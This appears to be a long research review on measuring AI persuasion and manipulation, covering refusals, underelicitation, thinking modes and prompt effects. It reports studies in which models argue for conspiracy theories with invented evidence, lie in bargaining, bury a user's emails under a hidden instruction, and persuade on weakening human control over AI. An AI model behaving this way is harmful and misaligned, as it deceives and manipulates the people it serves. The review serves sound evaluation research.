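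The tester can then ask the model for 150-word messages. If these move the readers who finish them by 9 points, and 80% finish, the effect per person reached is 7.2 points, and the original setup underelicited the model. If the short messages move nobody, the model lacks the ability for this use, even if it can persuade patient readers with longer messages. Slow replies raise the same issue in live chat, because a person may leave before the reply arrives, which a simulated target won't do.

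METR classifies some of these failures as "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps one task may hurt another. For example, an agent that checks every step can reach its text limit before it finishes. Length limits can also make results misleading. Dementaviciute and colleagues capped each message in one debate test at 512 tokens (word fragments). When they regenerated the answers without the cap, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.21. They note that such limits cut off reasoning models more than other models.

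### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that the tester records p and a separately, because a rise in the overall score could come from either. It also assumes that none of the changes alters the target or the scorer.

Switching thinking off is the least decisive of the four changes. If a model persuades better without its chain of thought, the test with thinking on underelicited it by definition, since testers could have used the better setting just as easily. If it persuades worse, thinking was helping, but the prompt could still have been poor. The change could also affect whether the model agrees to try. Fine-tuning is hard to interpret for a different reason. It can raise the score under any of the three explanations, so the main clue to which one is right is how quickly the score rises.

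| Explanation | Refusals removed | Prompts improved | Thinking switched off | Model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Little change | Little change | Little change, or a fall if thinking was helping | No rise within the budget, or a slow one that needs many examples |
| Unwillingness | Large rise in score | Rise only if the model agrees to try more often | Attempt rate may move either way, with little change in effect when attempting | Quick rise, mainly in attempt rate |
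| Underelicitation | Little change | Rise in effect when attempting, if the prompt was the problem | Rise if the chain of thought was getting in the way or using up a length limit | Quick rise in effect when attempting |
| Test cannot register skill | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change, and skilled human persuaders score no better |

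## Refusal and half-hearted attempts

If a model scores low because it is unwilling, excluding its refusals should raise its score, and it should persuade well when it tries. Several research groups have counted refusals and attempts separately from success, which makes both predictions testable.

### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. Five require rational persuasion, such as talking a simulated person into eating less meat or rewriting a text to make it more convincing. The other four require manipulation: playing the con game MakeMePay, playing the codeword game MakeMeSay, arguing for a wrong answer in a debate, and convincing a target of a false claim.

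The tests use different scales, so the researchers compared the tests' rankings of the models. A correlation of 0 means two rankings are unrelated. Across the eight tests with reliable results, the average correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.25 when refusals counted as zero. Random noise explains little of the disagreement, since correcting for it raised the average only to 0.29. Leaving out refused and empty replies raised it to 0.34.

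Refusals therefore lowered the agreement by about a quarter, and nearly all of the effect came from two models. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, which accounts for more than half of the effect. Most of the rest comes from MakeMePay, where Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI with downloadable weights, refused nearly every conversation. Outright refusal was otherwise uncommon, and only seven of the 135 combinations of model and test had a refusal rate above 25%.

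Claude Fable 5.1 placed in the top two on four of the five rational tests and in the bottom two on all three reliable manipulative tests. It never played MakeMeSay, so its score there doesn't measure its skill at the game. Someone who saw only the manipulative results might mistake it for one of the weakest persuaders of the fifteen models.

Tests of the same type also agreed more with each other than with tests of the other type, by 0.40 on average. Leaving out refusals cut this difference to 0.16, but adjusting for general ability, measured with a knowledge test and an instruction-following test, cut it to 0.13. The two explanations overlap because some of the more capable models decline manipulative tasks most often. The researchers also tried eighteen ways of grouping just eight tests, and after correcting for this, the difference between task types was no longer statistically significant.

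The study's tests shared one simulated target and one judge, which probably made their rankings more alike, so the original tests might agree even less. The researchers had access only to released models, so they could not see how a pre-mitigation version of Claude Fable 5.1 would have played MakeMeSay. The average correlation between tests was 0.00 among the five models they ran through developers' services, which included the most capable ones. Five models are too few to say much about any one pair of tests, but the result is a reason not to rank leading models by a single test.

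### Corrections in place of refusals

The refusal counts above include only direct refusals. The software checked for a refusal signal from the provider, standard refusal phrases, or a written decline at the start of a conversation, so a model that changed the subject would count as having tried.

The researchers measured indirect refusals on the false-claim test, where such refusals are easier to recognize. Each model had to write 1,320 paragraphs of misleading evidence, one for each of eleven persuasion strategies on each of 120 questions. The target read a paragraph and then answered the question, and the attempt succeeded if the answer contained the false claim. GPT-4.1-mini, which was also the target, labelled each paragraph as supporting or correcting the claim.

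GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused directly, so corrections account for nearly all the paragraphs that it declined. Its 91% success rate comes from the 36%, or about 475 paragraphs, in which it argued as asked. If the corrections convinced nobody, its overall score is:

S = (0.36 × 0.91) + (0.64 × 0) ≈ 0.33

The fifteen models directly or indirectly declined between 12% (LG's EXAONE 4.0.1) and 84% (Claude Fable 5.1) of paragraphs. A model that declines 84% of the time can score at most 16%, while one that declines 12% and succeeds at the median rate of 63% on the rest would score 55%. The overall ranking on this test mostly reflected willingness, with a correlation of −0.81 between how often a model declined and how well it scored.

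When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that argued as asked, the false-claim test's average correlation with the other seven reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The test is in 7 of the 28 pairs, so by rough arithmetic this change alone would raise the overall average from 0.25 to about 0.4. Refusals probably explain more of the disagreement than the rise to 0.34 suggests. How much more is unknown, because nobody has counted the indirect refusals on the other tests.

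### The selection problem

GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% may overstate its ability, because the claims it defended may have been the easier ones. Suppose a test has 60 plausible false claims and 40 absurd ones, and two equally skilled models would each succeed with 90% of the plausible claims and 30% of the absurd ones if they attempted them all. A model that attempts every claim succeeds 66% of the time, while one that attempts only the plausible claims succeeds 90% of the time and looks far more persuasive.

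The published figures limit how large this error could be. With full effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate would be 33% if it failed in every case where it had written a correction instead, and 97% if it succeeded in all of them. To match the median of 63%, it would need to succeed in about 47% of those cases, roughly half its rate when it tried. That seems likely, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the other models also chose which claims to defend.

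The models that declined most often generally had the highest success rates when they tried. Selection could explain this, since models that decline more may be left with easier items. Differences in skill could also explain it, because more capable models declined more often (a correlation of 0.76) and probably write better arguments.

Comparing models only on the claims that all of them defended would make the difficulty equal. But if the most cautious model avoided every absurd claim, the comparison would exclude those claims, and a tester wouldn't learn how well that model could defend them. Testing a pre-mitigation version avoids this problem, provided that it attempts every claim.

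Selection can also make a model look weaker than it is. A model might agree to argue for a false claim but decline to use the most effective methods, such as inventing a witness. The persuasive effect measured when it attempts the task would then come from its milder arguments.

### Willingness to argue for harmful things

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, built a test that measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) count any message as an attempt if its apparent goal is to shape someone's beliefs or actions. They reason that an argument that fails with one person might work on another, and a model can cheaply make the same argument to thousands of people.

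The test has 600 topics in six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and acts that almost everyone considers seriously wrong. The researchers instruct a model to persuade a simulated user of a statement the user initially disbelieves. A second model then classifies each reply as an attempt, a refusal, or neither.

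Every model tried to persuade on all the harmless topics. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini ever refused on controversial issues and human control. These three also refused almost all of the seriously harmful topics, whereas the chat model GPT-4o attempted most of them. On a test of harmful persuasion, o3 and o4-mini would therefore score close to zero however skilled they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, attempted around 30% of the seriously harmful topics.

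GPT-4o's refusals also depended on the form of the request. It tried to talk a user into a seriously harmful act on 59 of 100 topics, but refused every direct request for help with the same acts. A low rate of harmful answers on an ordinary safety test is therefore weak evidence that a model will decline to persuade.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported on newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted to persuade on fewer than 10% of the seriously harmful topics. They also refused 15–20% of the topics on conspiracies and human control, which their predecessors had almost never refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted nearly everything, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted 35% of the seriously harmful topics.

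Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate on seriously harmful topics also depended heavily on its reasoning setting. It was about 90% on the low setting and about 25% on the high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both settings, so more reasoning doesn't affect every model's attempt rate in the same way.

Google's own tests also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but they didn't show that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, with error bars too wide to establish a difference. They think the newer model is probably both more willing and more effective, and the data don't rule out a large improvement.

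### Weak and fading attempts

On many of the harmful topics, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B neither refused nor argued for the act. When asked to encourage someone to commit a crime, for example, it might discuss why investigators study that crime. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the model could be hesitant or unable to make the argument. It argued readily for harmless statements, so it is unlikely to lack a general ability to persuade, but it may still have struggled to find arguments for indefensible ones.

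Attempts to persuade also became less common over ten rounds of conversation, as models drifted onto side topics or began to flatter the user. This happened even with harmless facts, where ethical objections can't explain the decline. The judge counted no replies without an attempt in the first round, 8 in the second and 37 in the third, against 2,970 attempts in total. In a long game such as MakeMePay, a model could therefore lose points by drifting off task, which a better prompt might fix.

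A model's effort is difficult to measure. When the researchers had models write at different levels of persuasive intensity, the judge could usually tell an attempt from no attempt, but with 100 levels its ratings were close to guesswork and it repeatedly gave certain scores, such as 85. The researchers therefore kept to a yes-or-no decision, which counts both weak and brilliant arguments as attempts.

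Even whether a message counts as an attempt is debatable. In a sample that left out obvious refusals, the judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of messages, and on 77% for the seriously harmful topics. When five different judges rated the same GPT-4o conversations on those topics, their attempt rates ranged from 57% to 74%. If a model's overall score were 10 points and replies without an attempt counted as zero, its effect when attempting would be 17.5 points using the strictest judge's rate and 13.5 using the most lenient judge's. A tester who reports this figure should also say how the judge defined an attempt.

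### Conspiracy theories and real people

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a chatbot would argue for conspiracy theories and how much its arguments changed people's beliefs, in conversations with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. Participants who had heard the case for the theory then talked with a second chatbot that corrected the false claims.

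The researchers told the models that they could invent evidence, except where the table notes an accuracy instruction. A judge decided from the first substantive message whether the model was arguing for the theory as instructed. The table covers only the conversations in which the model was supposed to argue for the theory.

| Model | Attempt rate | Average change in belief | Claims rated false |
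|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with accuracy instruction | 85% | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-4o argued for the theory 97% of the time with or without its standard safeguards, and the small difference in persuasive effect was not statistically significant. For this model and task, tests of the released version measured about as much persuasive ability as tests of a version without refusals would.

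GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued for the theory in 21.4% of conversations, openly refused in 15.6% and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Participants who talked with it lowered their belief in the theory by 14 points on average. In the score formula, b, the value of a non-attempt, was therefore strongly negative. If GPT-5.2's attempts had no effect, the other conversations must have lowered belief by about 18 points on average. If its attempts raised belief by 20 points, similar to Grok 4, the others must have lowered it by about 23.

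If the researchers had counted every non-attempt as zero, GPT-5.2 would have scored between 0 and about 4 points under the same two assumptions. It would have seemed unable to change people's minds, even though it had shifted them considerably in the opposite direction. A general inability to persuade is therefore a poor explanation. It is still uncertain how well GPT-5.2 could promote a conspiracy theory, because it rarely tried. If the study's eight groups were about equal in size, it tried with only around 34 people.

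The other recent models in the study can also reason, yet they argued for the theory in 88–97% of conversations and were more effective than GPT-4o. Differences between the developers' safety training therefore seem a more likely cause of unwillingness than reasoning itself.

A model could also hold back by avoiding lies while still arguing as asked. Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer false claims than Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro and had the largest average effect of the three. The models differ in many other ways, so these results don't show whether avoiding lies makes a model more or less persuasive.

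**The accuracy instruction.** In one experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its average effect when promoting a theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.55, while its effect when arguing against one barely changed. The attempt rate fell to 85.2%, because the model often started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the effect when attempting:

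4.55 = (0.852 × a) + (0.148 × −14.4), so a ≈ 7.8

Assuming that standard GPT-4o always tried, weaker attempts account for about 4.1 of the 7.4 points lost under the instruction, and conversations in which the model stopped arguing for the theory account for about 3.3. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model not complying, but by this calculation noncompliance explains slightly less than half of it. GPT-4o could still mislead people with accurate facts, for example by leaving out context.

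GPT-4o may have refused to promote the most far-fetched theories while readily arguing against them. If so, its arguments for and against would cover different sets of theories, and comparing them all would be misleading. To avoid this selection bias, the researchers worked out whether the model would also have complied with the opposite instruction in each conversation, and kept only the conversations in which it would have.

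In this matched set, promoting a theory under the accuracy instruction was still about 3 points less effective than arguing against one. The 95% interval ran from nearly 0 to 6, and the analysis was exploratory. The comparison removes one source of bias, but it can't show how well GPT-4o would have promoted the theories it declined to argue for.

The researchers also asked participants in the last experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, but the share of participants who said they would share a post supporting the theory rose by only about 9 percentage points, an increase that was not quite statistically significant. The model had argued as instructed 97% of the time, so refusals can't explain the small effect. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they privately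 believe.

### Scores before and after safety training

In OpenAI's tests of its early reasoning models, the released o1 was clearly unwilling to write political messages. If OpenAI had counted the refusals as losses, the model would have scored zero, although its pre-mitigation version was nearly even with GPT-4o.

The fall in o3-mini's MakeMePay results after safety training is harder to interpret. Unwillingness could explain it, but OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* reports only payments and dollars, not how often the model attempted the con. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the fall came from refusals and how much from half-hearted attempts.

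Refusal can't explain every low score. Safety training had no clear effect on o1 in the same game, and deep research did badly at the codeword game even though OpenAI found that it doesn't refuse to play.

A pre-mitigation model may also be less compliant than its name suggests. On OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests, pre-mitigation o1 avoided unsafe answers 96–100% of the time, depending on the category, and pre-mitigation o1-mini 99–100% of the time. Pre-mitigation o1-preview did so only 57% of the time in one category. These requests covered matters such as harassment and criminal advice, so the models may have behaved differently in a persuasion test. Testers should still count refusals in the pre-mitigation version too.

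### Willingness changes with the setting

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings. The models bargained over tokens, contributed to a common fund, debated factual claims, sold products, sat on a hiring-style committee and sorted emails. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions discouraged or permitted manipulation, what the model stood to gain, and how useful manipulation would be.

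Zaman and colleagues then ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of the first five settings when the instructions permitted manipulation. The average correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.055, and four of the ten correlations were negative. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales. The researchers conclude that the models have no stable tendency to manipulate.

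That conclusion is plausible, but six models is a very small sample for testing it. Even if two rankings of six models were unrelated, their correlation would vary by chance with a standard error of about 0.45. The two scores also measured different things. The bargaining score counted lies, which depend mostly on willingness, while the debate score counted how often jurors changed their minds, which also depends on skill and the jurors' prior beliefs. The rankings could therefore disagree even if each model were equally willing in both settings.

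The email task gives clearer evidence because it records what each model did, whether or not it fooled anyone. The model sorted a user's inbox under a hidden instruction to bury messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints. In nearly every version of the task, Claude Opus 4.7 did not single out those messages, even when the instructions permitted it. With the same permission, four of the other models suppressed them at rates from 25% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 72% for Llama 3.3 70B. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 was in the middle of the group in the debate, sales and committee settings, so a tester who saw only the email task would wrongly expect it to decline manipulation everywhere.

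Models can also avoid manipulation because it would leave them worse off. In the bargaining game, each model privately knew how much it valued the tokens and could exaggerate to get a larger share. When the researchers set the penalty for lying higher than any possible gain, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, the only chat model in the group, barely changed. With only one chat model, we can't tell whether reasoning caused the difference. But the reasoning models had lied more when the penalty was lower, so they were able to lie and weren't refusing on principle.

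## Whether thinking before replying helps a model persuade

A reasoning model and a chat model differ in size, training data and safety training as well as in the chain of thought, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of thinking. A tester can make a cleaner comparison with a model that has a thinking mode, by running the same weights with the chain of thought on and then off.

### The same model with thinking on and off

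Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had seven language models try to persuade one another in pairs. Three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and the small Hunyuan-7B, have a thinking mode, and they ran these three with it on and with it off.

The main test used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and counted only questions that the target had already answered correctly. The researchers gave the persuader a wrong answer, told it "Do not question the accuracy of the answer", and asked it to explain why the answer made sense. The target read the explanation and answered again with a single letter. The persuasion rate is the share of questions on which the target switched to the wrong answer.

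When the target saw only the finished reply, switching thinking on changed the average persuasion rate by −8.7 points for Gemini, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan. This is weak evidence that thinking hurts persuasion, because the rate fell by about 3 points on average across the three models but rose for one of them.

Zhao and colleagues ran a smaller check on opinion claims, in which the target rated its agreement from 1 to 5. Hunyuan moved each of three targets almost equally far with thinking on and off. It moved them between 86% and 93% of the possible distance in every case, which left little room for a difference to appear.

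Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking may have added conflicting content to the replies. A model that works through an exam question will often find the right answer, and its argument for a wrong answer could then express some doubt. They did not test this idea.

Unwillingness could produce the same result. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, attempted far fewer harmful persuasion tasks on a high reasoning setting than on a low one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash may likewise have been more reluctant to defend a falsehood after thinking. The study's persuasion rates don't separate attempts from corrections. Suppose Gemini's messages succeeded 50% of the time when they argued as asked and 10% of the time when they corrected the answer. The extra share of corrections needed to explain its whole loss would be:

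8.7 / (50 − 10) ≈ 22%

To check whether models persuade less after thinking because they are reluctant to mislead, a tester could ask the same models to argue for the true answer with targets that had answered wrongly. If thinking still lowered the persuasion rate, that reluctance could not be the reason.

### Showing the chain of thought to the target

Zhao and colleagues also ran a version in which the persuader sent its chain of thought along with its reply. This raised the persuasion rate by about 21 points on average, far more than hidden thinking changed it. The target may have found the reasoning convincing, so they replaced the reasoning with other text to see whether the gain would disappear. Hunyuan was the persuader, and the target was Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model.

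| Text added to Hunyuan's reply | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own chain of thought | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Gemini's chain of thought on the same question | 32.4% |

The real chain of thought added 19.5 points, and padding with no content added 16. Repeating the conclusion worked better than either. The target was therefore biased toward accepting longer messages.

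Gemini's chain of thought lowered the rate by 14 points, so content had some effect on the target. Zhao and colleagues conclude that poor or conflicting reasoning does harm. But they did not match the length of Gemini's text to Hunyuan's, and Gemini's text may have mentioned the correct answer, which would make the target more likely to keep that answer.

To separate length from repetition, the researchers then added fixed amounts of text. The table gives the persuasion rates in per cent.

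| Added text | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0 | 52.5 | 55.6 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| Random tokens | 54.7 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 66.2 |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Length alone matters, since the rate for padding rises by about 21 points between 20 and 1,000 tokens. Restating the conclusion has a separate effect, since 20 tokens of conclusion added 16 points while 20 tokens of padding barely changed the rate. In a further control, the researchers kept the added text at 362 tokens, the average length of Hunyuan's reasoning, and varied how much of it was conclusion. One sentence of conclusion, with padding for the rest, gave a rate of about 73%, and ten repetitions gave about the same. Placing the sentence at the beginning, middle or end also made little difference.

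A person would be very unlikely to change an exam answer because of several hundred blank symbols, so this looks like a weakness of the simulated target. The padding could have distracted the small model from the question and left it to copy the only answer proposed, which may not count as persuasion in the ordinary sense. The substitution experiment used one persuader, one target and one set of questions, so other targets may have a weaker length bias or none.

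Length doesn't dominate every automated test. Dementaviciute and colleagues had fifteen models rewrite text and compared the versions using a scorer trained on human judgements. Removing the effect of length barely changed the models' ranking, and the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.93.

If reasoning models write longer messages, a target that favours longer messages should give them higher scores, so this bias can't easily explain their low scores. It does complicate the comparison of thinking on and off. If Gemini wrote shorter replies after thinking, it could have lost points just because of their length. To measure the effect of thinking, a tester should match the length of the replies.

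When Zhao and colleagues switched on the target's own thinking mode, persuasion rates fell by an average of 3.4 points if the persuader's chain of thought was hidden and 10.4 points if it was visible. A persuader will therefore tend to look weaker when tested against a target with thinking on than against one with thinking off.

### A reasoning model that ranked first

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) tests persuasion in longer conversations. The persuader argues for a claim in up to four messages, and the target rates its agreement from 1 to 5 after each one. The score is the change in agreement as a share of the largest possible change. The paper uses 961 debatable claims, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions.

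Among the chat models in the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o persuaded best. When the researchers added newer models, the reasoning model o4-mini was the most persuasive on both debatable claims and misinformation, and it was also the hardest to persuade. Its persuasiveness is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models are generally unable to persuade other models.

The ranking doesn't show that reasoning caused o4-mini's result, because o4-mini differs from the other models in many ways. Dementaviciute and colleagues later ran an adapted version of the debatable-claims test on fifteen models and found a correlation of 0.90 between persuasion scores and general capability. A newer, more capable model would probably have done well even without writing out a chain of thought.

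The scores also depend on whether the target reports its opinion accurately. Human annotators read 125 of the conversations and agreed with the target's reported stance 76% of the time, counting only whether it supported, opposed or was neutral on the claim. This agreement is reasonable support for the method, but it doesn't show that the same arguments would persuade people. When asked to pick the more persuasive of two arguments that people had already rated, GPT-4o was right only 54.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

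Zhao and colleagues had left o4-mini out of their opinion test because it refused so many questions that there were too few answers to score, yet it was the top persuader in the other study. Both studies took claims from Perspectrum, a collection of debate topics, so the instructions may have mattered more than the subject matter.

Bozdag and colleagues also found that most models persuade better when they agree with the claim. This is another reason to be careful with the MMLU results, since every persuader in that test had to defend a wrong answer. In the longer conversations, some persuaders gave in to the target's objections and began to argue for the other side. Thinking makes targets harder to persuade, so it could also help a persuader hold its position over several messages, a benefit that a single-message test can't show.

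### Understanding the other side

A persuader often needs to work out what the other person believes, wants or feels, an ability called theory of mind. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three multiple-choice tests of this ability. HiToM covers nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla believes. ToMATO covers the mental states of people in a conversation, and ToMBench covers a wide range of emotions, desires and intentions.

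Two of the models have a thinking mode. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with thinking off and then on.

| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

Thinking helped in three of the six comparisons and hurt in the other three. More thinking also lowered o3's score on HiToM, from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest, though effort made little difference on the other two tests. Gong and colleagues describe the drop as a collapse of slow thinking on difficult social problems.

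A length limit may explain part of the collapse. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so some may have been cut off. The researchers also tried stopping the chain of thought early and making the model answer immediately. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on HiToM, better than with unrestricted thinking or none, so the original setup underelicited the model. The improvement could mean that long reasoning confuses the model, or simply that the forced stop guaranteed an answer.

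Thinking has similarly mixed effects on how well models read persuasive conversations. *PerSo* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen-3.5 with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the largest model's accuracy at recognizing emotions from 41.0% to 48.75%, but lowered the middle model's accuracy at recognizing intentions from 73.75% to 66.5%. *PerSo* suggests that thinking helps when the cues are subtle and adds little when people state things plainly.

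In bargaining, the amount of thinking affected the length of negotiations more than their outcome. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) ran 720 supply-chain negotiations with GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort. Every negotiation ended in a deal, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.95 at low effort to 2.53 at high effort. The buyer's share of the gains stayed between 36.5% and 41.4%, with no significant difference between levels. The model was thinking at every level, so the experiment can't show how it would negotiate without thinking.

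### A reasoning model against human persuaders

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared o3 with human persuaders in a game about policy proposals. The persuader wants the target to choose one of three proposals and knows all their effects, while the target knows only some of them. In the paper's example, proposal A would speed up the development of language models and proposal C would make them less safe. A target that cares about speed and safety starts out preferring C, switches to A on learning those two facts, but chooses B if the persuader reveals everything. The persuader therefore has to choose which facts to reveal, and this requires knowing what the target already knows and values.

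The persuader could see the target's knowledge and values in one condition and had to find them out by asking in the other. The target in the first experiment was a rule-based bot that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts. The targets in the second were people playing a role with assigned values, and those in the third were people with their own views. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

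| Target | Persuader | Had to ask | Could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rule-based bot | Human | 29% | 22% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People playing a role | Human | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own views | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own views | Human | 37% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to ask about the target's knowledge and values. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders did (4.7 per game compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. With people as targets, o3 scored higher than the human persuaders in both conditions, but the difference was statistically significant only when the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values.

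A tester who used only the bot and the harder condition would have concluded that o3 could not persuade. The same model then changed the choices of about half the people it talked to, while asking them almost nothing. People were easier to persuade than the bot because they volunteered information and could choose the persuader's proposal when they lost nothing by doing so.

The 94% in the last experiment comes from only 18 games, and the researchers had to discard more than half of all trials because the target's first choice did not match the values inferred from a survey. The study also did not include a chat model or a version of o3 with less reasoning, so it can't show whether thinking caused either the failure with the bot or the success with people.

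### What could cause a real deficit

The most direct evidence is for poor adaptation to the listener. o3 did well when the researchers told it what the bot knew, but failed when it had to find this out and then act on it. Moore and colleagues caution that other limits, such as weak planning over several steps, could produce the same pattern. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) examines a similar question in bargaining, namely whether models that can infer a counterpart's preferences adjust their offers accordingly. A weakness of this kind did not stop o3 from persuading people, but it might matter in the codeword game, where the persuader has to steer one particular target.

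Verbosity has much less support as a cause. In the substitution experiment, extra text raised scores with the simulated target. It can lower scores when the target penalizes irrelevant or unhelpful facts, as the rule-based bot did, or when a test cuts off long messages. Whether long messages put people off is a separate question that experiments with human targets can measure directly.

It is still a conjecture that self-contradiction carries over from the chain of thought into the reply. The drop caused by Gemini's reasoning in the substitution experiment is only loosely related, because the target in that experiment read the reasoning itself. A direct test would have readers who don't know the thinking setting count the concessions and contradictions in finished replies. If replies written after thinking contained more of them, researchers could remove them and see whether persuasion improved.

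Training on checkable tasks is the broadest explanation. Rewards for correct answers in mathematics and code might teach a model to treat conversation as a logic problem. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) offers some indirect support. When a colleague says "some of the guests have left", people usually understand that others are still there, although the sentence would also be literally true if everyone had left. Most of the models tested gave "some" this everyday reading, or "or" a similar one, less often when they thought before replying. A persuader that takes people too literally could miss an objection, but the study did not measure persuasion.

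DeepSeek built R1 and its chat model V3 on the same base model, so comparing them gives a rough indication of the effect of reasoning training. In tests by Gong and colleagues, R1 scored lower than V3 on HiToM (54.9% against 69.4%) and ToMATO (74.9% against 78.2%), but higher on ToMBench (80.1% against 76.3%). Their training also differed in other ways, and the length limit may have lowered R1's scores.

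Comparing a reasoning model with thinking on and off can't show whether reasoning training made it less persuasive, because both modes use the same trained weights. For example, a chat model might shift opinions by 12 points before reasoning training and by 8 points afterward, whether thinking is on or off. Comparing the two modes would show no difference, even though the training reduced the effect by 4 points. A difference between the modes would also be ambiguous, because the developer may have trained one of them more carefully for conversation.

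To measure the effect of mathematics and code training, a developer would have to give it to only one of two copies of the same base model. The developer would also have to give both copies the same conversational and safety training, put the same effort into prompting them, and test how well they persuade the same kinds of people.

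## Prompts, fine-tuning and message format in experiments on people

Most of the evidence on thinking modes comes from simulated targets. Experiments on people are much larger, and they have varied prompts, training and message formats instead. Researchers randomly assigned people to these variations, so they can measure how many points of attitude change each choice adds or removes.

### Eight prompts for the same task

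In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants first rated their agreement with a political position on three questions, each scored from 0 to 100. They then talked by text with a model that was trying to persuade them, and answered the same questions again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

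The study covered 707 positions on subjects such as healthcare, housing and immigration. Its 19 models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. None was a dedicated reasoning model such as o1 or DeepSeek-R1. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random.

| Prompt | What it told the model to do |
|---|---|
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, with no further advice |
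| Information | Present many facts and much evidence |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's own moral values |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical devices from debates in the UK Parliament |
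| Mega | Use any or none of the strategies above |

The information prompt worked best. It moved people by 10.60 points on average, against 8.34 for the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues report this as a 27% gain, which sounds larger than it is on the rating scale:

8.34 × 0.27 ≈ 2.3 points

A participant who would have finished at 60 after talking to a model with the basic prompt would finish at about 62 with the information prompt.

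The next-best prompt gained only 1.37 points over the basic one. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, both drawn from research on how people persuade each other, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. A tester who based a careful prompt on that research would therefore have underelicited these models. The mega prompt, which let the models choose among all the strategies, also did worse than the information prompt, so the models didn't reliably choose the best one.

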